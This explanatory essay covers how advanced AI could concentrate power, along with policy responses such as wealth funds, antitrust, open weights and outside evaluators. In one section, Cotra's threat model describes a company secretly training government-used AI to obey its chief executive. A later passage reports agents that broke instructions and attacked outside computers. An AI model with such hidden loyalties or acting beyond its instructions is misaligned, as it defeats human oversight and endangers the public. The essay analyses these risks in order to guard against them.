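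In 2014, Ross and Jørgen Andersen offered a way to reconcile these findings. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the money from oil, but then many governments took over their oil industries. From about 1980, oil seemed to help autocrats stay in power. On this reading, the damage comes from money that reaches the government without passing through its citizens. This raises a concern about proposals to put AI companies under public ownership, because a state funded by AI profits would depend less on its taxpayers.

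Norway shows that the outcome depends on who controls the government when the money arrives. It was an established democracy when oil companies found its first large field in 1969, and it has remained one. The Gulf monarchies spend generously on their citizens' health, education and jobs, but give them little say in government. If AI has the kind of effect that oil had there, people could end up comfortable but powerless, which differs somewhat from the neglect that Drago and Laine predict.

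States don't necessarily neglect people whose work they don't need. Most retired Americans do no paid work, yet the two main federal programmes for them, Social Security and Medicare, take about a third of the federal budget. Retired people vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cut their benefits. Drago and Laine's supporters can answer that votes count only because people enforce the result, such as election officials, judges and soldiers who would refuse to keep a defeated president in office. Even an oil monarchy needs human guards. No state has yet been able to do without both its workers and its soldiers, so we can't tell from history whether the right to vote would be enough to protect people in a state that could.

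### Institutions that drift

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary people could lose power even if nobody seeks more of it. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. As AI replaces people in each, the pressure to serve them weakens, and changes in one make changes in the others harder to resist.

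Suppose a bank lets AI decide who gets a loan, because AI is faster and makes fewer mistakes. Other banks follow to keep their customers. The regulator can't check millions of decisions by hand, so it uses AI too. The finance minister reads AI summaries of the regulator's reports and of letters from the public, many of which AI also wrote. Each change may be an improvement, but by the end no person understands how the country decides who can borrow. Anyone who wanted to change this would have to rely on the same systems for information and advice.

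If these systems still do what people ask, voters could presumably notice the problem and demand a correction. Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is that competition discourages anyone from acting first. A bank that keeps human loan officers loses customers to one that doesn't, so each bank has a reason to wait for the others. Governments can solve that problem within a country by applying the same rule to everyone. For example, large passenger planes must carry at least two pilots, so no airline can undercut the others by flying with one. The problem is harder to solve between countries, especially in defence, where a government may fear that a rival that makes decisions faster will win a war.

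In an interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar described a version of this future that includes some deliberate influence. She imagined American elections in which the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins, and voters accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

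### Money and testimony in American politics

People and companies with a stake in AI are already spending money to influence American elections. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI safety law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

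Together these sums are less than 2% of the roughly $9 billion that all sides spent on the 2022 midterm elections, although both groups could raise more as the 2026 vote approached. A group can still have a large effect by spending its money on a few races, because other legislators may decide that regulating AI isn't worth the risk. But the companies were partly paying to oppose each other, so the company that spends most is more likely to gain influence than the whole industry is to take over policy.

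Rich people can spend heavily against a ballot measure when they agree. In November 2026 Californians rejected a one-time 5% tax on billionaires after opponents spent $378 million against it, according to the economist Mariana Mazzucato's *Taxing oligarchs is not enough* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). Someone with $20 billion would have owed $1 billion, so they could have paid for the entire campaign and still saved money. The tax would have affected billionaires in every industry, so the $378 million does not measure the influence of AI companies. Voters may also have opposed the tax for their own reasons, such as fear that rich residents would leave.

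AI companies have also gained a larger voice in Congress. Stanford HAI classified the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI.

| Witnesses from | 2017–18 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 37% |
| Government | 35% | 10% |
| Universities | 26% | 15% |
| Other, including charities and campaign groups | 26% | 38% |

The mixed "other" category is slightly larger than industry, which Stanford HAI calls the largest group. The early percentages are also based on few witnesses, with only five in 2017 compared with 102 in 2025. Legislators may invite companies because companies know the most about their own systems, or to question them in public. The figures are good evidence that Congress hears from companies more than it used to, but not that Congress does what companies ask.

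In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a federal bill, although several large technology companies had supported the ban. State legislatures passed 150 AI laws that year. In December, however, President Trump gave companies that wanted fewer state rules some of what they wanted by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

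### A company against its own government

Cotra asks what would happen if a company became stronger than the state that is supposed to control it. If AI that does AI research turned the company's short lead into a very large one, only the company's AI might be good enough to detect the company's cyberattacks, frauds or propaganda. The police and the army would then have to rely on the company they were supposed to be watching.

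The company could sell its AI to the government but train it to obey the chief executive, so the government would be full of AI systems that the chief executive secretly controlled. Or it could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

Cotra's argument holds only if the government does nothing during the months the company is pulling ahead. That seems unlikely if officials know what is happening. A developer's computers are in large data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and the government could cut the power in an afternoon. In June 2026 it suspended access to Anthropic's best models with a directive to the company. A reader who posts as Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company takeover and would have its own dangers.

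The best reply on Cotra's side is that officials may not know what models a developer has, because developers can use a model internally without announcing it and the federal centre that tests new models is small and poorly funded. If a company's AI already ran much of the government, officials would also find it hard to switch off without stopping the government's own work. Cotra would require developers to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders checking that they do.

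The usual historical comparison is the East India Company, which Queen Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757 about 3,000 of its troops defeated a much larger army at Plassey in Bengal, after company officers conspired with one of the enemy's commanders. Eight years later the company won the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. By the early 1800s it had about 200,000 soldiers, more than many European states had.

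A company can become a government, as the East India Company did in India, but that company never overpowered the British government. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, when it needed a public loan to survive. Parliament then gave ministers power over its political decisions in 1784 and ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813. The British government took over its territory in 1858, after a large rebellion. This history supports the idea that a company's home government can eventually control it. It is much less comforting for everyone else, because full control took 85 years, and millions of people in Bengal died in a famine in 1770 while the company kept collecting taxes. A frontier AI developer might similarly obey the US government while dictating terms to a small country that depended on its AI.

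The East India Company depended on people in a way that an AI developer might not. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and the rebellion that ended its rule began when some of them mutinied. On the other hand, the British state had given it a legal monopoly and allowed it to wage war, and no government has given an AI developer anything similar.

### What could hold an owner back?

Rival companies and states are the most familiar check on an AI leader's power. Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, notes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly on them, and argues that restraint took hold only after others had the bomb. But the United States dropped both bombs in the first month of a monopoly that lasted four years. It then let the Soviet Union catch up, although some people urged it to use its advantage while it could. This is encouraging evidence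 that a lead in a powerful technology need not become permanent rule. However, the United States had few bombs for most of that time, only about a dozen in 1947, whereas a leader in AI could run as many copies of its system as its chips allowed.

An owner also needs staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Employees can evidently decide who runs an AI developer, but here they used that power to restore its leader rather than restrain him. Such threats will matter less as AI does more of the research.

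Chip suppliers are a slower check on an AI owner who seizes power. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and it relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. If they refused to supply the owner, the chips already installed could still run for years. A cloud company or an electricity supplier could act much faster, provided the owner didn't control them too.

Courts can stop an owner only if they are quick enough and someone enforces their rulings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, while people and institutions keep working at their usual speed. In 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington took 200 days to rule on Anthropic's petition against the Pentagon. If technology were advancing ten times as fast, that would be equivalent to:

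*200 days × 10 = 2,000 days, or about five and a half years*

By the time a court ruled, the AI systems might be long out of date. Courts can issue emergency orders within days, but they need officials to carry them out, and by then those officials might have been replaced by AI systems that obey the person breaking the law.

Owners may not fully control their own AI. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, already make countless decisions that no person reviews, and pursue goals that can differ from those of their makers and users. In several incidents in 2026, developers' agents broke their instructions and attacked outside computers, which showed that control is still imperfect. Anyone planning a coup with such systems would be taking a large risk. That risk offers some protection against coups, but it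 would disappear if researchers learned to make AI reliably obedient, which most AI safety researchers are trying to do for other reasons. A reckless owner might also attempt a coup before AI is reliable.

### How likely do researchers think it is?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an essay from Forethought's newsletter by an author who posts as nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Most of that risk involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy pulls ahead of democracies in AI, or that an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. The routes in which company leaders act alone add up to only about 8%, largely because their own government could notice their growing power and step in.

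The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who doubts either assumption should use a lower number. For example, a person who thinks there is a 70% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that it would then be reliably obedient, would get:

*0.7 × 0.5 × 23% = 8%*

That would be the chance of a few people taking control in this way, not the total chance of disaster, because a superintelligence that obeys no one might be at least as dangerous.

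The estimates are mostly the judgment of one author, nonplus, who says the ranges are wide and combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects generally to precise-looking probabilities of AI catastrophe and recommends examining the paths to disaster and the assumptions behind the numbers. By that standard, the breakdown by route is more useful than the total. It suggests that considering companies and governments separately may miss one of the most likely cases, in which a company supplies the AI and a head of government supplies the legal authority. The White House accord and the Pentagon's contracts show how closely AI companies and the government already work together, although neither is evidence of a plot.

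A larger group of experts also considers the risk serious. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030.

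Power centralisation came fourth of 24 risks, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. The top three all scored 3.49, so its exact position means little. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%), or 11% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Random choices would have given 12.5% (3 in 24).

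The 18% and 23% estimates measure different things and cover very different periods. Saeri and colleagues defined power centralisation to include unfair distribution of AI's benefits and rising inequality as well as concentrated power. A catastrophe could mean permanent authoritarian rule, but it could also mean more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is a much lower bar.

The experts surveyed may be more worried than their colleagues, because some volunteered and 79% were from Europe or North America. They also disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks that have already occurred, such as cybercrime. Earlier forecasting research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher probability than people with good forecasting records do, so the experts' estimate of 18% is probably too high.

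## What could spread control or benefits more widely?

Some plans for AI would spread money, some would spread access to models or computers, and some would spread the power to make decisions. Success at one may do little for the others. In 2025, for example, Alaska paid each eligible resident $1,000 from a state fund built on oil revenue, but the payment didn't give anyone a say in where oil companies drill.

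### Promises and taxes

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, asks AI companies to promise now that they will give away part of any extraordinarily large profits later. It measures profits against the output of the whole world. In one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe:

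*1% × ($1,200 billion − $120 billion) + 20% × ($2,000 billion − $1,200 billion) = $171 billion*

No company has earned anywhere near $2 trillion in a year. That is part of the clause's appeal, because managers can more easily give up money they don't expect to have. But no frontier developer appears to have signed one, and it might be very hard to make a company that rich keep its promise. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

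Governments can tax AI companies without their consent. OpenAI has suggested some taxes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), though Altman called the ideas a starting point. A tax on profits could raise little for years, because developers spend so much of their income on research. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss in 2025 and in the first nine months of 2026.

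A tax on revenue would avoid that problem. In 2025 Amodei suggested a rate of about 3%. Applied to Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, the tax would raise about $2 billion a year, or $6 for each US resident. Customers would probably pay part of it through higher prices.

### A public share in the companies

A public wealth fund would own shares on citizens' behalf and pay them from the returns. People who agree on little else support the idea, but they differ widely on how large the public's stake should be. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Trump told TIME "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company.

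Suppose a fund held 10% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's value when it listed, and paid out 4% of its assets each year:

*$150 billion × 4% ÷ 340 million residents = about $18 each*

The table applies the same calculation to other funds. The last row imagines a national fund with as much money per person as Alaska's.

| Fund | Assets | Yearly payout | Per US resident |
|---|---|---|---|
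| 5% of OpenAI, at the $1.4 trillion valuation it sought | $70 billion | 4% | $8 |
| 10% of a $1.5 trillion company | $150 billion | 4% | $18 |
| Sanders's fund, by his estimate | $7 trillion | 5% | $1,029 |
| Alaska's fund, scaled up | $41 trillion | 4% | $4,800 |

A fund that pays out 4% of its value a year would need $8.5 trillion to give every American $1,000 annually. If it owned only 10% of each company, those companies would have to be worth $85 trillion in total, more than the US stock market at the end of 2025. A modest stake could do more good if the money went only to the people who need it most. The $6 billion from the Anthropic example would give the poorest tenth of Americans about $176 each.

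The fund would also need cash to pay out. Anthropic plans no dividends, as Mowshowitz notes, so the fund would have to sell shares. If it sold 4% of its remaining stake each year and the share price stayed flat, a third of the original stake would be gone after ten years, along with any votes attached to those shares.

Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would take voting power in AI companies as well as money. A company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales would have to hand over half its shares. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list supplied by Congress, and the commission would vote those shares to block decisions that hurt the public. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

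The $200 million threshold could hurt competition. A company with sales of $199 million would owe nothing, but at $200 million it would lose half its stock. A start-up near the threshold would have a reason to stop growing or to sell itself to a larger firm that had already paid.

Sanders told the Associated Press that the public could not lose money, "even if there is a bust in the bubble" (Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026)). The fund would pay nothing for its shares, so it could not lose money on the purchase, but its payments to the public would still fall with the share price. The US government's stake in Intel was worth as much as $61 billion in 2026, then fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The government has announced 43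 such deals, many of them on untested legal authority, and nobody manages them as a single portfolio.

Any public fund also gives the government a conflict of interest. If voters receive a cheque that depends on AI companies' share prices, officials may hesitate to delay a dangerous model. Sanders's commission would have a duty both to promote public safety and to keep the fund solvent. His bill, like the ones to ban superintelligence, will lapse in January 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, Vice President Vance says Trump wants Americans to have a stake but prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash.

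### What Alaska's dividend did

The share of Alaskans with jobs did not fall after the state began paying residents a cash dividend in 1982, although critics of cash payments often expect people to stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the first dividend. They also found that part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason employment held up is that people spent the money locally, so shops and restaurants needed more staff even if some recipients chose to work less.

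This is fairly good evidence about a small payment to everyone, but weak evidence about an income large enough to replace wages, because the dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. Alaskans also spent it in an economy where employers wanted more workers, which might not be true if AI did most jobs.

Alaska also shows that a popular dividend isn't secure. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help balance the state budget, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could. The fund holds more than $89 billion, but the 2025 dividend used less than 1% of that. The state now spends most of what it takes from the fund on government services.

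### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights spreads access without public money. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter in favour of open-weight models, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* reports that the signatories asked governments to expand access to computing, pay for datasets and testing tools, and avoid rules that might slow development.

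The signatories have commercial reasons to want this. Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud all signed, and people who download a free model still need chips to run it. Truthout argues that control would therefore stay with the companies that own the infrastructure. But a hospital that runs a model on its own machines gains some independence, since the developer can't withdraw the model or read patient records.

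American policy currently favours open weights, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan encouraged developers to release them. European law excuses open models from some paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. But nothing obliges developers to publish their next model, so the supply of open models depends on their goodwill.

### Public computers and a "CERN for AI"

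Governments can also give researchers computing power. In 2023 a US federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years. A pilot began in 2024, largely on donated computing, but Congress has not funded the full program. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer AMD have promised over $1 billion for the Genesis Mission, a Trump science program, and the government was expected to add $100 million, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Researchers would get $100 million in computing credits, slightly less than Anthropic spends on compute in a day.

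The European Union is opening "AI factories" around its public supercomputers and wants up to five much larger sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip were as powerful as 2.5 H100s, the five sites together would have roughly as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

Other Europeans want a "CERN for AI". CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva, where member states contribute according to national income, have one vote each and publish the results. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a similar laboratory for AI. So far the European Commission has started a much smaller pilot called RAISE, which supports AI in science.

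Amazon's chief executive said in July that the company would spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026. Most of that is for AI and cloud computing, and some is for warehouses.

| Programme | Budget | Amazon spends this in |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | 5 hours |
| Genesis Mission pledges | About $1.1 billion | 2 days |
| National AI Research Resource, as proposed | $2.6 billion over six years | 4 days |
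| Five large European sites | €20 billion, public and private | 5 to 6 weeks |
| "CERN for AI", as proposed | €30–35 billion over three years | 2 months |

Even the largest of these budgets, averaged over its three years, is only about a third of what Anthropic spends on compute each year. Public computers can still support much useful work, such as checking companies' claims about their models or studying diseases that no company would profit from treating. But when OpenAI and Anthropic donate the computing, researchers who want to criticise those companies may worry about losing it.

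If a shared AI laboratory did reach the frontier, publishing everything would let anyone misuse the results, while keeping them secret would leave a few officials in control of them. Forethought makes the second objection to a single national project. CERN never had this problem, because physicists could publish the discovery of the Higgs boson without helping a criminal or giving up a product worth billions.

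### Competition law

Competition authorities can block mergers, ban exclusive contracts and, in extreme cases, break up companies. Many economists and critics of large technology firms want the authorities to use these powers on AI, and Sanders's bill would require a break-up. The companies usually answer that they need scale to compete, including with China.

The most relevant American ruling so far is about search engines. In September 2025 a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and its Gemini app, but refused to make it sell the Chrome browser. The Justice Department had earlier asked that Google sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the request after Anthropic, which competes with Google in AI, objected that a forced sale would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. Britain's competition authority decided in 2025 that Microsoft's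 partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation.

Antitrust enforcement is slow, which is a serious weakness. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and the remedy came almost five years later. ChatGPT did not exist when the case began. Following Wheeler's advice to act before a financial crash would mean opposing mergers nobody has proposed yet.

Competition law can also get in the way of safety. Agreements between rivals to hold back a product are highly suspect under it, and the industry-wide slowdown Amodei has called for could look like one. Developers would probably need a government exemption, but the Trump administration does not want them to slow down.

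### Bargaining over data

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that writers, researchers and other producers of information should negotiate with AI developers as groups. The paper starts from an old problem in economics. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and whoever has the most money and computers gets most of the value. AI makes this worse because a model can extract what is useful from millions of documents at once.

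One novelist who withholds her book makes no difference to a model, but half a million authors acting together might. Besides payment, they could ask for reports on what the model learned from their work or limits on how the developer uses it. But sellers who agree on a price can look like an illegal cartel, so Vincent and colleagues ask competition authorities for a "safe harbor", a formal assurance that such groups are legal.

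ASCAP, which American songwriters and music publishers founded in 1914, licenses their work collectively. A court order has limited its power over prices since 1941. News publishers have had a harder time. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there.

People's power to bargain over their data depends on how badly developers need it. Developers have already copied most of the public internet, and reinforcement learning has made them less dependent on new text. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, but the authors had bargaining power because of evidence that the company had downloaded pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on books it had bought was legal. Groups with scarce information that is still private, such as hospitals or engineering firms, are probably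 in a better position to bargain.

Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation could achieve the same result, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. But their plan needs help from the same governments. It would also pay people who produce valuable information, and they aren't necessarily the people who lose most from AI.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't restrain a developer if they don't know what it is building. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will keep this promise whatever the rest of the industry does. Ideally, evaluators would test models that only staff can use and warn the government if something looked dangerous.

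AI evaluators could find serious problems and still fail to get them fixed, as bank supervisors have. US regulators assign teams of examiners to the largest banks, with legal powers that no AI evaluator has. Yet before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had found serious weaknesses and did not make it fix them in time. AI evaluators who depend on the company for access, and perhaps for their fees, would find it even harder to insist on fixes. They would be more useful if a law guaranteed their access and let them publish their findings without the company's permission.

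### Models that refuse their owners

A developer could also train its models to refuse certain orders from anyone, including its own chief executive. This would address the danger of AI soldiers or officials that obey one person. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, says it should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

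The company that writes the rule can also remove it. Anthropic says its constitution does not fully apply to some specialised models, and a customer can't easily check what a model learned in training. Checking this would require several people with different employers to inspect the training and confirm that the government is running the model it produced.

Even an honest rule needs a definition of "illegitimate". Training a model to refuse to help with an obvious coup is fairly uncontroversial. But if a president and a court disagree about whether an order is lawful, the model's response could decide the matter in practice, even though nobody elected the people who trained it. The Pentagon has already objected to suppliers setting limits beyond the law, and it would presumably object more strongly to a model that refused orders based on its own interpretation of the law.

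### Legislatures and the military

Legislatures have a better claim to set these limits. Congress can ban a military use of AI, refuse to pay for it, or require reports about it. In December 2024 it declared that AI should not weaken the rule that a human must act before the United States uses a nuclear weapon. But the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is an internal directive, which the head of the department can rewrite without asking Congress.

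Laws also tend to regulate the methods lawmakers knew about when they wrote them. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) reports that in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that its analysts had searched Americans' phone location data without a warrant in five investigations. The agency had bought the data commercially. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.

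Legal limits on surveillance matter more as AI improves. Alex Randall, a former adviser to Britain's defence ministry quoted by Freedom Bunker, points out that East Germany's secret police kept files on a third of the population but never had enough officers to read them. AI could read everything, so the law may have to limit surveillance that a shortage of staff used to limit.

### Is wider control more dangerous?

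Spreading control makes it harder for one owner to dominate everyone else, but it also puts dangerous capabilities in more hands. Suppose that one in every thousand organisations would cause a catastrophe in a given year if it had a model that could help. With five such organisations, the chance of a catastrophe that year is:

*1 − 0.999⁵ = 0.5%*

With a thousand organisations, it is:

*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%*

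The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a single misuse is enough and nobody can stop it. Those assumptions may roughly hold for a model that helps someone engineer a deadly virus, but not for rigging an economy or overpowering a state, which are possible mainly when one group has a capability that others lack. A second and third owner make that kind of abuse harder. Cyberattacks fall in between, because wider access lets more attackers do damage but also lets more defenders repair software.

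Both general positions therefore look too simple. Someone worried about engineered viruses has good reason to oppose publishing the weights of a model that could design one, but that worry doesn't justify a single company owning the best model for writing software or running an office.

Reuters reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus defended concentrating control and capital in "ever fewer hands" to reduce AI's risks (The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*). That wording is the reporters', and the passages they quote support only a narrower claim about who should run Anthropic, not how many companies should exist. Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic also warns in the filing that AI could "concentrate power and wealth in ways that could harm society".

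Critics object even to the narrower claim. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) complains that shareholders will have "zero voice" and will have to trust seven founders to do the right thing for humanity. That exaggerates a little, since ordinary shareholders do vote, but the founders can outvote them. Randall adds that the founders warn in their letter about surveillance by authoritarian governments without explaining how to prevent it, and argues that the danger isn't limited to foreign dictatorships. Anthropic's government customers use its models for intelligence collection.

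Restricting access to a capability also works only while others can't build it. Open-weight models are only about four months behind, so a cautious developer may gain just enough time to fix the most urgent flaws. To keep a capability restricted for years, governments would have to stop everyone else, including developers in China, from publishing a similar model, which would require far more centralised power than any company has now.

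Measures that spread control or benefits without sharing the model itself conflict much less with safety. Neither a dividend nor a law against autonomous weapons gives anyone a weapon. Outside evaluators add some risk, because each extra person with access could leak or steal something, but a few dozen vetted people add far less than a public release. A developer can therefore have a good safety reason to keep its weights secret but no good reason to turn evaluators away.
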